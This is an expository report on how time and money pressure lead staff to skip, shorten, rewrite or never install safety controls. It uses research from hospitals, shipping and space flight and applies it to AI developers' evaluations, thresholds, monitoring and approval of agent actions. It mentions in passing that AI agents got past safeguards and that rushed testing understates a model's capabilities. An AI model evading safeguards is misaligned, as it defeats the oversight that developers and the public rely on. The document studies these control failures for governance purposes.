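# How deadline and revenue pressure lead staff to bypass safety controls, and what this means for AI governance

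## Safety controls and the ways staff get round them

In hospitals that use barcodes for medicines, a nurse scans the packet and the patient's wristband before giving a dose. Software compares both with the doctor's prescription and raises an alert if they do not match. The scan is the last chance to catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient. But a nurse with too many patients on an evening round may find that one has no wristband and that another's packet will not scan. Clinical pharmacists in *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* said that barcodes on curved or transparent surfaces often fail, and that staff have no time to try each code when a packet carries several. The nurse may then give the dose unscanned, scan a copy of the patient's barcode from a sheet of paper, or scan several patients' medicines together before starting the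 round. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) reported workarounds like these in most of the doses they observed in four Dutch hospitals, and far more often where each nurse had six or more patients.

Organisations that operate pipelines, reactors, aircraft and other dangerous systems rely on safety checks that take time. Staff and managers who are short of time or money often skip, shorten or reinterpret those checks. Most research on this behaviour comes from outside artificial intelligence. But the companies that build the most capable AI models now depend on similar checks, operated by people with launch dates to meet, and the older research can help assess whether those people are likely to bypass them.

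### Controls, violations and workarounds

A safety control is a check, barrier, approval or monitor meant to stop a hazardous action or catch it in time. *What is a safety 'control'?* (Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, 2026) reviewed the literature and found no common definition, with "barrier", "defence" and "safeguard" often used for the same thing. The clearest distinction it reports comes from Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, which calls a control a barrier if it is robust enough to rely on by itself, and a safeguard if it only supports the barriers, as procedures, warning signs, cross-checks and training do. The institute sets no threshold between the two, so one firm's barrier may be another firm's safeguard. The distinction still matters for bypass, because a great many controls, including most of those at AI companies, work only if someone takes the time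 to carry them out. A nurse has to stop to do a scan that protects a patient, for example, whereas a fixed steel guard over a blade takes up nobody's time during the shift.

A procedure is the written sequence of steps for a task, including the steps that operate a control. A bypass is any act by which staff or managers avoid a control or make it ineffective. The definition has to be this broad because executives can make a control ineffective without handling it directly.

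A violation is a deliberate departure from a procedure. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes violations from errors, which are unintended. Pressing the wrong button is an error, while skipping a step to save time is a violation. HSE says that violations are usually well-meaning and rarely malicious, and that they often occur where the task or equipment is badly designed. The psychologist James Reason, discussing the Chernobyl operators in *The Human Contribution*, likewise calls violations "deliberate but non-malevolent". Staff who commit them don't intend the accident that occasionally follows.

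Pressure can also cause errors. Carayon (2007), in *Production Pressures*, discusses an anaesthetist who was already supervising three operations when colleagues pressed him to cover a fourth procedure. He took the wrong muscle relaxant from the refrigerator, a mistake he had never made before. Carayon attributes the mistake at least partly to the rush, but acknowledges that causation is hard to prove in a single case. Picking up the wrong vial was not a bypass, but knowingly leaving the label unread to save time would have been, even if the result for the patient was the same.

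"Workaround" is a looser term, meaning an informal practice that gets the job done when the prescribed procedure is slow, awkward or blocked. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies, of which only 17 defined the term. Many workarounds are also violations, and some of them help the patient. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* (Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft, 2018) includes a case from a British pharmacy in which staff supplied an expired controlled drug to a dying patient who needed it urgently. The number of bypasses therefore does not measure harm, and a high number may mean that the procedure is poor.

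### Deadlines, revenue and workload

Production pressure is pressure to produce more, or sooner. Carayon uses a definition from the anaesthetist David Gaba and colleagues that covers anything that leads staff to put output ahead of safety, including hidden incentives as well as open orders. The Canada Energy Regulator (CER) warns the companies it oversees about leaders who put work demands, schedule or budget first. CER's *Safety Culture Threat* fairly closely matches a division into workload, deadline and revenue pressure.

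Deadline pressure comes from having to finish work by a set date. One sign of it, according to CER, is that leaders become less strict about procedures once work falls behind schedule. Revenue pressure comes from money the organisation wants to earn or fears losing. Some researchers include it in the definition of production pressure. *The impact of emotional contagion on workplace safety*, for example, defines the term in relation to goals for profit and efficiency. Workload pressure comes from having more tasks than the people present can do properly, whether or not a deadline or a sale is at stake.

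The three pressures should be distinguished mainly because they need different remedies. Extra staff relieve an overloaded ward but do little about a sales target. In real cases, though, the pressures tend to occur together. One dispenser told Jones and colleagues about scribbling a signature on a prescription that the prescriber had forgotten to sign. It was the end of the day, the pharmacy was very short of staff, and it would not get paid without a signature.

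### Four forms of bypass

What happens to the control can take four forms.

1. Staff do the check but cut it short. A pharmacist facing a queue holds up a box and asks the patient, "have you had this before?", in place of the full accuracy check.
2. Staff skip the check. A nurse gives the dose without scanning anything.
3. Managers rewrite or waive the rule so that the work complies. An AI developer finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month interval had run out, and the next edition of its policy allowed six months, as Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's change log.
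4. Managers promise a control and never install it. A plant manager tells inspectors that a second alarm is coming, and then spends the money elsewhere.

Jones and colleagues instead use a scheme from Reason that sorts violations by occasion: routine shortcuts, attempts to improve on a restrictive rule, responses to understaffing, and emergencies. That scheme is better for understanding motives. For governance, it is more useful to sort violations by what happened to the control, because knowing this largely establishes who could have noticed and who made the decision.

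Patient-safety researchers call the person in direct contact with the hazard the "sharp end", after the scalpel, and the layers of organisation behind that person the "blunt end". PSNet's *Active Error (or Active Failure)* explains that failures at the sharp end get noticed first. Skipping a scan is a sharp-end decision made in seconds, and it leaves a gap in the log wherever software records the scans. A check cut short is harder to find because the tick or signature is still there. One dispenser described a busy pharmacy where medicines went out without the pharmacist's clinical check, and the pharmacist did the checks in a batch at the end of the day. Anyone who later looked only at whether each prescription had been checked would find nothing missing.

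Staff also do not reliably report workarounds. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) spent 91 shifts or part-shifts on Australian hospital wards for *I know I shouldn't but …* and found that some nurses denied using or tolerating workarounds that the researchers routinely observed. Official documents almost never mention workarounds.

Supervisors, executives and sometimes regulators can rewrite or waive a rule, which a ward nurse has no authority to do. They usually do it in writing, which makes the change harder to recognise as a bypass, because an auditor who compares practice with the current rule finds that they match. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) builds on Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster to argue that an organisation can complete every one of its safety processes and still drift towards failure. But rules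 also need revising in good faith. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because a short one encouraged rushed, lower-quality testing, and that may well be right. To tell a repair from a bypass, someone has to compare successive versions of the rule and check whether the hazard got less scrutiny afterwards, which few outsiders can do.

The hardest bypass to notice is probably a promised control that managers never installed. Operators have no step to skip, and staff may not know that anyone promised one. Whoever holds the budget makes the decision, often by not acting. To find the gap, someone has to remember the promise and check whether the control exists.

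Staff who bypass a control are sometimes carrying out someone else's decision. In Jones's study, an area manager told a pharmacist not to report an error with a controlled drug because the report meant a lot of paperwork and the patient was unharmed. Giving frontline staff formal authority does not fully solve this. Carayon recalls a car plant where any worker was allowed to stop the assembly line, but those who did became known as the weak link, and in practice stopping the line was not an option.

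### The controls on AI models and agents

"AI developer" here means a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Four of the controls on these models matter most for understanding bypass.

Before releasing a model, a developer runs tests called evaluations to check for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice produce a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks. The developer's own specialists run most of them, sometimes with outside evaluators. A good evaluation has to draw out the model's best performance, for example by letting it attempt a task many times and keeping the best answer. Hurried testing tends to make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, though it judged the risk low.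 Testing takes specialist labour and computing time, and above all it delays revenue from a finished model by days or weeks.

Developers use the test results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it needs stronger safeguards. They set these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are their published policies on the tests and safeguards a model needs. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra.

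Senior management operates this control. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide whether it is adequate. They then inform the board, but they need its explicit approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. This control can cost far more than the tests, because crossing a threshold can require new security systems or delay a product. Anthropic concedes that work on its safety goals can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities.

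The same two officers, who apply the policy and answer for the company's commercial results, also propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting a separate trust. This arrangement does not show bad faith, but it makes rewriting the rule an easier way to bypass it here than on a hospital ward. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to these voluntary frameworks, so the stakes extend beyond the companies.

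Developers also use models inside the company, often before the public can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment. It appeals to companies because AI researchers' labour is scarce and expensive, and a model that can do part of their work gives its owner a lead over competitors. The control is monitoring, which means keeping logs of what staff and models do and searching them for signs of trouble. Safety and security teams do this, so they are watching their own colleagues. Monitoring takes storage, computing and engineering time, and it can slow down the researchers whose work the company most wants to speed up.

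Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this monitoring exists. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI analyse the logs for concerning behaviour by people or models, but its safety roadmap describes its goals as "not hard commitments". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company made its own monitoring and containment work more urgent in August 2026, after AI agents got past safeguards. Stix and colleagues want each developer to have a dedicated team to supervise internal use and a board above it to oversee the decisions. Until a developer has built the controls it announced, the bypass to look for is a failure to build them.

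Human approval of an AI agent's actions is the control that ordinary workers will meet. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, which can involve editing files, sending messages and running programs. Before certain actions, it pauses until a person approves or refuses. That person is whoever set the agent to work, such as a programmer or an office clerk, and is seldom a safety specialist. Approving a request takes seconds, but reading it properly takes longer, and there may be dozens of requests in a day. Of the four AI controls, this one is most like the nurse's scan. The user can approve requests without reading them, or switch the prompts off where the software allows it.

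### How researchers study bypass

Researchers need different methods to study how often staff bypass a control, why they do it, and whether pressure is the cause. To learn how often it happens, they have to watch staff work, as van der Veen and colleagues did, and to learn the reasons, they interview them. Observation can't establish that pressure is the cause, since a ward with more patients per nurse may differ from other wards in many ways. Experiments can test this by randomly giving some people a tight deadline or a demanding target and comparing them with the rest, though the stakes are usually small and the tasks artificial. Workplace records cover real jobs over months and can show whether bypass rises with pressure, but only for departures that leave a trace in the data.

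Official investigations with the power to demand documents and testimony are the best sources on how a disaster unfolded and what executives knew or waived. They uncover rewritten rules and missing controls that an observer on the shop floor would never see. But because they begin from a catastrophe, they cannot show how many other organisations took the same shortcuts without one. Barkett and colleagues accept this limit for their three case studies, which they offer as evidence of how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. Much of the record on AI developers consists of what the companies publish about themselves, and it contains the least information about internal deployment.

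## Theories of why pressure leads staff to bypass controls

The main theories agree that pressure leads people to bypass controls, but they disagree about whether those people know the risk they are taking. A heavier penalty might well stop a manager who drops a check to save money, knowing that somebody will probably get hurt. It will do much less to stop a manager who sincerely thinks the check is useless because skipping it the last thousand times did no harm, so the organisation needs some other way to show him the risk.

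### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Much of the later work builds on a model by Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) observed that almost nobody follows rules to the letter, because whoever writes an instruction usually has one task in mind, while the person doing the work has several to do at once. This is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. Researchers repeatedly found that operators modified their instructions even in nuclear power plants, where procedures are very strict, and that the violations looked quite rational given the workload and the time available. Rasmussen concluded that listing departures from procedure would explain little, so he asked what pushes everyday practice in one direction.

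He pictured a space in which each point is a way of doing the work. Three boundaries enclose it:

- Economic failure: beyond this boundary, the work costs more than the organisation can bear.
- Unacceptable workload: beyond this one, staff cannot or will not keep up.
- Functionally acceptable performance: beyond this one, people lose control of the hazard, and an accident may follow if they can't reverse the step.

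Managers put steady pressure on the work to move away from economic failure (the cost gradient), while workers find their own ways to move it away from excessive workload (the effort gradient). Practice also varies a good deal from day to day as people adjust to local conditions, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Variations that save money or effort tend to survive, so practice migrates towards the third boundary.

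On a short-staffed evening, the nurse with the barcode scanner is close to the workload boundary. Hiring another nurse would relieve her workload but move the hospital closer to economic failure. If she stops scanning, she reduces her workload without adding to the hospital's costs. Bypassing a control is often the only adjustment that eases both pressures at once, and staff can do it without deciding that patients matter less.

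Rasmussen drew safety campaigns as a "counter gradient" that opposes the pressures of cost and effort. Campaigns can hold practice back from the boundary of safe operation, but only while they continue, since those pressures never stop. He was also sceptical of widening the safety margin by technical means. People tend to use up the extra margin, as he thought they had with ships' radar and anti-lock brakes, and the redesigned system may then leave less room to recover when something goes wrong. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it and give them practice in coping there.

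The boundary is very hard to see because designers of hazardous systems usually provide several defences, so that one failure does not cause an accident. A worker who bypasses one defence therefore sees no consequence. The safety of the bypass depends on whether people elsewhere have kept the other defences working, which the worker cannot check. Rasmussen expected such defences to deteriorate over time wherever pressure to cut costs dominates.

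One of his examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorries carried excess loads, the company took on too many passengers, and operations managers pressed the crews to hurry. Each group was economising within its own job and could not see how much of the safety margin the others had already used.

Organisations therefore estimate where the limit lies. *Going Solid* (2005), which Rasmussen wrote with the physician Richard Cook, adds this estimate to the model and describes a point of operation that moves constantly. Managers draw a marginal boundary some way short of where they think accidents begin. When work crosses that line without harm, they treat it as a near miss and pull back. But the harmless crossing also suggests that the line was too cautious, so they may redraw it closer to the real limit,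 whose position they still do not know.

### Simulations of drift

Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's diagram into equations in *Modeling Rasmussen's dynamic modeling problem* (2021). They used system dynamics, a method for simulating quantities that affect one another over time. Their simulations reproduced the drift. Under pressure to improve performance, the simulated organisation moved towards the margin and ended up at very high risk of catastrophic failure.

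*Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) explains the simplifications the method required. Morrison and Wears put everything on one axis, with safety at the top and efficiency at the bottom, and merged the economic and workload boundaries. They also let experience move both limits. After a spell of riskier work without an accident, managers lower the safety margin, which weakens the push back towards safety. They also come to expect the new level of efficiency, which strengthens the push away from safety, so each change makes the next more likely.

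This shows that the factors Rasmussen described are enough to produce drift, which was not obvious from a diagram. It leaves open whether any real organisation has them in the proportions needed.

Nizar and colleagues separated workload from cost again and applied the model to shipping companies, where managers ashore often do not know what crews do at sea. In one scenario the managers saw only some of the crew's risky shortcuts, and in the other they saw all of them. Over 100 runs of each scenario, the average number of accidents in 15 simulated years was 13.1 with poorly informed managers and 7.8 with well-informed ones. For shorter periods the reduction was between 35% and 42%. These percentages should not be read as forecasts, because the variables have no real units and the team fitted none of them to shipping data. The result also assumes that managers respond to the dangers they learn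 about, which would not hold if they accepted the shortcuts because they save money.

Regulators can drift too. *When operators and regulators fall into a confidence trap* models a plant whose engineers gradually fix its common faults. As failures become rarer, the regulator perceives less risk, trusts the operator more, and agrees to a smaller buffer against disaster. Meanwhile, the operator pushes for productivity, and the industry stops updating its standards because nothing seems to be wrong. The disaster variable stays at zero until the likelihood of a disaster exceeds the remaining capacity to prevent one, and then it jumps. Everyone in the model is reassured by the decline in common faults, which is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The mechanism is plausible, but a model with 43 adjustable parameters could probably fit many different histories.

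### Normalisation of deviance and the calculating manager

In all these models, people misjudge the risk. Many outsiders assume something simpler after a disaster, which is that the managers knew and did it for the money. Criminologists have a version of this view. Robert Kagan and John Scholz wrote in 1984 of firms as "amoral calculators", which break the law when they expect to gain by it. Such a manager skips a check if

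$$B > qF + pL$$

where $B$ is the saving, $q$ the chance of getting caught, $F$ the penalty, $p$ the chance of harm, and $L$ what the harm would cost the manager or the firm. The loss to the victim enters only so far as the firm has to pay for it. On this view the remedy is to raise $q$, $F$ or $L$ through inspections, fines and liability.

Diane Vaughan developed normalisation of deviance largely in opposition to this account. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) restates her definition as a gradual process in which deviant practices become acceptable in the absence of perceived harm. A group first accepts a small departure, perhaps after debate. When nothing bad happens, the departure becomes the new baseline, and people judge the next one against it instead of the original standard. The total change can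 alarm an outsider who compares the first step with the last, but people inside the group only ever made it in small steps.

Vaughan's main evidence against calculation was that NASA managers had acted openly. Before the *Challenger* launch, they had repeatedly waived a known problem in writing, which people who think they are doing wrong don't usually do. She thought production pressure still mattered, but that it worked less through conscious trade-offs than through the culture, where keeping to schedule had become part of what everyone considered good work.

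Sedlar and colleagues add a mechanism from the political scientist Larry Heimann to explain why competent managers might approve each step. A new organisation with a dangerous technology mostly fears acting when it should not, so it adopts strict precautions. These work, accidents are rare, and managers start to worry about spending resources on unnecessary precautions instead. Each year without an accident makes the precautions look more wasteful, so managers relax them based on what looks like good evidence.

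Both accounts can be true of one organisation. Sedlar and colleagues quote a case from the process industries in which a senior manager put extreme pressure on his staff to produce and made many decisions that placed money ahead of safety. The operators concluded from this that safety could not be much of a problem. They stopped feeling vulnerable and started using workarounds. The manager may well have been calculating, while his staff sincerely believed they were safe. An investigator would find normalisation by interviewing only the operators, but might find calculation by reading only the manager's emails.

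### What one person learns from skipping a check

Sincere people can come to believe that a valuable check is useless. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes, is due 30 times a day, and prevents harm once in 10,000 uses. Someone who always skips it saves an hour a day.

If each skipped check has the same, independent chance $p$ of causing harm, the chance that $n$ skipped checks cause no harm is $(1-p)^n$. This person skips 3,000 checks in 100 working days, so with $p = 0.0001$ the chance that nothing goes wrong is $(1-0.0001)^{3000}$, or about 74%. If 500 people do the same, each day they skip 15,000 checks and cause about 1.5 harms.

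| Who skips the check | Skipped checks | Expected harms | Chance of no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 1 day | 30 | 0.003 | 99.7% |
| One person, 100 days | 3,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| One person, 220 days | 6,600 | 0.66 | 52% |
| Ten people, 100 days | 30,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 500 people, 1 day | 15,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 500 people, 5 days | 75,000 | 7.5 | 0.06% |

After 100 days, about 370 of the 500 will have skipped thousands of checks without a single bad result. They will have saved an hour a day, and in their experience the check does nothing. Most of their colleagues will agree. The other 130 or so will have seen at least one harm, but they can easily blame bad luck, because skipping the check made no difference every other time.

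The 370 are reading far too much into their experience. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that the check is useless and that it prevents harm once in 10,000 uses. After 3,000 skipped checks without harm, that person should be only 57% confident that the check is useless. The same clean record would turn up about one time in twenty even if the risk were ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing any harm at the true rate of 1 in 10,000, one person would have to skip the check for about 1,000 working days. Even long-serving staff rarely have enough experience to judge a control like this alone.

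The organisation does have enough data, since all 500 have 1.5 expected harms a day between them. But it can learn from the harms only if somebody records both them and the skipped checks, and connects the two. The harm may appear on another ward or months later, and staff have good reasons not to report skipped checks. For this reason, Rasmussen treated safety as a control problem and warned that no control system performs better than its measurements.

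Someone who weighed these figures would not necessarily skip the check. Preventing one harm takes 10,000 checks, or about 333 hours of work, which is worthwhile if the harm is a death but not if it is a mild rash. If the harm is serious and the organisation bears the loss, a selfish but well-informed manager would keep the check. When staff persistently skip a check that prevents serious harm, this suggests that the people in charge are misinformed or that someone else bears the loss.

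A second defence makes people's own experience an even worse guide to the risk. Suppose a later check catches 99% of what the first one misses. Only one skipped check in a million now causes harm, and someone who always skips has a 99.7% chance of a clean record over 100 days. All 500 together cause one harm in about 67 days. But as long as most staff do the first check, the people who do the second also see almost no errors, and may decide that theirs is the redundant one. If they stop too, harms rise a hundredfold, back to 1.5 a day, an example of Rasmussen's moving boundary in which the risk changes though nobody in the first group has changed anything.

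### Tolerated violations and everyday trade-offs

In theories of normalisation, people stop seeing the risk. René Amalberti, a French physician who has studied safety in aviation and medicine, gave more weight to what supervisors tolerate. English and Vincent (2026), in *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?*, summarise the framework that he and his colleagues published some twenty years ago. In this framework, all safety-critical work involves minor deviations from written procedure, which team leaders and managers often welcome because they make the work efficient. Amalberti called this state "borderline tolerated conditions of use". Most deviations pass without comment, but several may occasionally combine to cause serious harm. Under high pressure, staff can move into a "forbidden space", where they clearly violate the normal limits of good practice and put patients at direct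 risk.

The early stage is easier to reverse than the later ones. At first, staff know that they are falling short because of the pressure, and they may return to good practice when it eases. If the pressure continues, the workarounds become entrenched and larger ones appear. When no harm is visible, or nobody is measuring it, staff begin to see the larger ones as acceptable too.

English and Vincent think the term "forbidden" is misleading in hospitals that are always short of people and supplies, because staff there work in that space every day. They describe junior doctors who must decide whether to give unscreened blood to a child with life-threatening malarial anaemia, because a surge of cases has used up the screened stock. These doctors know the risk and dislike it, but the alternative may be worse. Neither normalisation nor cynical calculation explains their choice. English and Vincent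 also describe burnout and moral distress among such staff, and propose saying instead that the health system tolerates the avoidable risk. This moves the blame to those who decide on resources, which seems right for a hospital without screened blood but would be too lenient on a profitable company that chose not to hire.

They also grade a ward's condition, from best practice to crisis, by the workarounds its staff use. On newborn units under mild strain, staff might agree to check stable babies' vital signs less often. Under greater strain they skip confirming where a feeding tube sits, and closer to crisis they treat babies without checking their identity. The scale is a proposal illustrated with earlier studies, and no one has yet tested whether it predicts harm, but a visitor could apply it before anything has gone wrong.

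In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), named for the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel argued that people can rarely be as efficient and as thorough as their work demands, so they constantly trade one for the other. They rely on rules of thumb, such as that something looks fine or that someone else will check it later. Under time pressure, they become less thorough. These shortcuts usually work, and an organisation without them would hardly get anything done. Hollnagel therefore denied that accidents need a special explanation, since they result from the same adjustments that make ordinary work succeed on most days.

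Hollnagel later built this into a contrast between Safety-I, which defines safety as the absence of accidents, and Safety-II, which defines it as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. As Jones and colleagues explain, Safety-I treats a violation as a source of risk, while under Safety-II it may be what kept the service going. Hollnagel's account usefully corrects the habit of treating each shortcut as the start of a disaster. But it gives little help in telling which shortcuts to stop, since the pharmacist who left the clinical checks to the end of the day was also trading thoroughness for efficiency.

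### Where the predictions differ

The theories can look like different vocabularies for the same behaviour, but they imply different things about what happens when circumstances change.

The theories differ on what staff will do once deadline pressure ends. If managers skip a check because they calculate that it benefits them, they will restore it when the benefit disappears. Under Hollnagel's theory, workers also become more thorough once they have time. If Vaughan is right, many will keep taking the shortcut because they no longer see it as a deviation. Under Amalberti's framework, the outcome depends on how long the pressure lasted. A hospital could test this without waiting for an accident by measuring whether staff bypass controls less after a busy period ends, and whether the drop is smaller after a long one.

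Penalties and inspections should deter staff who weigh the risks and benefits of a bypass, but have little effect on those who believe they are complying. They may do harm where Amalberti's later stages or English and Vincent's crisis conditions apply, because staff who cannot do all the checks will falsify the record. People who hide a bypass generally know that someone would object to it. The Australian nurses who denied workarounds that researchers had watched them use had evidently not forgotten the rule. Where a bypass has become fully normal, we would expect staff to record it openly, as Vaughan found. Concealment isn't decisive evidence against normalisation, though, because people also hide practices they think harmless from managers they think unreasonable.

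The theories are harder to tell apart by how staff respond to a near miss. Well-informed staff who weigh risks against benefits should raise their estimate of the risk. Vaughan's theory suggests that the group will be reassured because no harm resulted. In Cook and Rasmussen's account, staff quickly return to safer practice but later accept working closer to the limit than before, so researchers who stopped observing after a week would probably see only the return to safer practice.

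Managers usually add another control after an incident. If people adapt as Rasmussen expected, staff will use some of the added safety margin to work faster. Sedlar and colleagues cite chemical and medical authors who make a similar point: staff may treat a new protective measure as the solution to a known problem and feel free to bypass the older ones. English and Vincent worry instead that an intervention in an overstretched ward can take up staff time needed for other essential care, so they would stabilise the ward first. An organisation can count on a new check adding much protection only if it has some slack.

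### Testing drift before the accident

Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for all the academic literature on normalisation of deviance in high-risk industries, and found 147 distinct items. They excluded, among others, items about biology, items about industries without physical danger, and items that discussed only the space shuttle. They could not get the full text of another 20. The remaining 33 covered hospitals, oil and gas, chemicals, nuclear power, aviation, railways, firefighting and food processing.

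They used these to build a cycle in which production pressure, leadership, culture and badly designed procedures encourage deviations. If no loss follows and nobody responds to the near misses, people come to accept the risk, which makes the next deviation easier. The same components turned up in all the main sectors, which is some reason to think the idea applies beyond them.

The 33 works are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The review classifies 13 of them as conceptual articles, which discuss or apply the idea without new data. Most of the rest are retrospective, starting from accidents, incident reports or malpractice claims. The reviewers did not use a tool to assess quality because, they argued, such tools do not suit conceptual papers and case studies. Several authors applied Vaughan's theory to their own industry and found that it fits, which shows that the theory is flexible.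 None of the listed works followed a group of organisations forward in time to see whether those that drifted had more accidents.

The main objection to drift theories in general is that drift is easy to see after an accident. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, on patient safety, calls it a seemingly universal truth that people identify early warning signals in the aftermath of major accidents. But nobody searches the files of organisations that had no accident for the same signals. And if practically nobody follows rules to the letter, which is Rasmussen's own starting point, an investigator will always find a violation, whether or not it mattered. The theory is also hard to refute, because it treats any disaster as evidence that the organisation had crossed the boundary, while an organisation that has had no disaster may just not have reached it yet.

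The first reply is that researchers can test parts of the theory without waiting for a disaster. They can study whether pressure makes people bypass controls more often, and whether people worry less after a run of good luck. The review includes a few such studies. Train drivers in Australia told researchers that they were more likely to take shortcuts when running late, and over time they had come to read signals in ways that let trains move faster. In another study, experienced pilots described getting used to flying in bad weather and took more risks than less experienced ones. Although interviews like these can't rule out other explanations, such as the possibility that experienced pilots are simply better at flying in bad weather, they do cover people who had not crashed.

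Others have looked for records that change before an accident. Sedlar and colleagues describe work by Robin Dillon and others, who plotted the number of anomalies reported on each space shuttle mission and found a decline before both fatal accidents. The researchers thought staff had come to accept the anomalies rather than fix them. That may be right, but successful repairs would also lower the count, so the decline means little without checking whether the faults remain. *Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal* acknowledges that measures based on bad outcomes cannot capture the true state of a changing system, and that good advance indicators remain hard to find. In *On the edge*, Marcus and Nichols (1999) attribute the neglect of warnings partly to limited resources and how organisations allocate them, so the organisations under most pressure may also be the least able to look for warnings.

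The most literal way to use Rasmussen's diagram is to measure the distance to its safety boundary. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, points out that the diagram specifies no variables, units or measurable limits, and tries to supply them for software. When a request between two programs fails, the software often tries again. A retry may rescue the request but adds load, so engineers limit the share of attempts that may be retries. The safety margin is this limit minus the actual share. It can shrink because the software retries more or because somebody has tightened the limit, and Krasnovsky's program records these causes separately.

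In two of his test runs, retries made up 17% of attempts under a limit of 50%. A snapshot would have shown no difference between the runs, but the share of retries was falling in one and rising towards the limit in the other. When he lowered the limit to 20% for the second run, the calculated distance to the limit fell by 86%, although the software was behaving exactly as before. The same method would also expose the opposite case, in which managers relax a rule and everyone suddenly appears to be safer.

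Krasnovsky scripted the faults in these tests, and he has not shown that crossing the limits leads to a real failure. His measurements also leave out organisational pressure, the cause Rasmussen cared about. Software is a favourable case for measurement because it logs everything it does. A hospital or a management committee would have to agree on what to count before anyone could tell which way it was moving.

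## Experiments on deadlines, targets and rule-breaking

In experiments that assign pressure at random, targets make people more likely to break rules and misreport their results. Very short time limits probably don't make people more dishonest, although an influential experiment in 2012 suggested that they did.

### Missing a target by one word

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma had 154 undergraduates play seven one-minute rounds of a game in which they made English words from seven letters. The researchers told one group to do its best and gave a second group a goal of nine words per round. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it. The researchers chose a hard goal, which only about one in ten people had reached in a pilot study.

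The students then marked their own work. They had Scrabble dictionaries and at least 25 minutes, so they weren't rushed. For each round, they ticked a box to show whether they had made nine valid words. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their workbooks and answer sheets, without names, into separate sealed boxes. They did not know that a final round, with different letters for each person, would let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet.

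| Instruction | Students | Average valid words | Overstated at least once | Claimed nine words after making eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 5.46 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds (15%) |
| Nine words, unpaid | 44 | 5.83 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds (34%) |
| Nine words, $2 a round | 53 | 6.17 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds (48%) |

Students with a goal were two to three times as likely to overstate their results as those without one, mostly when they had narrowly missed the goal. Students who lied about only some rounds averaged 7.5 valid words in those rounds and 5.0 in the rounds they reported honestly. Careless counting can't explain the overstatements, because careless students would also have understated their results, and overstatement was significantly more common than understatement in both goal groups.

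The paid students took their own pay from an envelope, so they could have kept unearned money without making a false record. Only one took money for a round they admitted to having missed, and that was a single dollar. The others who took unearned money first ticked the box that entitled them to it. Similarly, when someone signs off a check that was cut short, the false record makes it easier to treat the work as properly done.

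The evidence is stronger for the paid goal than for the unpaid one. Only 10 students with an unpaid goal overstated, compared with 6 of those told to do their best. Schweitzer and colleagues called this difference significant on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-sided test, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 10% of the time for the unpaid goal and about 1% of the time for the paid goal. The two goal groups did not differ significantly from each other, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the money added. The goals also did not significantly increase the number of words, perhaps because a minute is too short for extra effort to help.

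Managers often set one hard target after another, and Welsh and Ordóñez tested the effects of this in 2014. *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016) reports that goals at first increased motivation and effort in their experiment, but that the two researchers thought pursuing difficult goals also drained people and weakened their self-control. That explanation relies on "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs down with use, which many psychologists now doubt. People might also cheat more under repeated targets because they have more targets to miss.

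### Whether haste makes people dishonest

The students in Schweitzer's study had plenty of time to decide whether to lie. In *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) tested whether people lie more when they have to decide quickly. They suspected that people's first impulse is to serve themselves, and that resisting it takes time.

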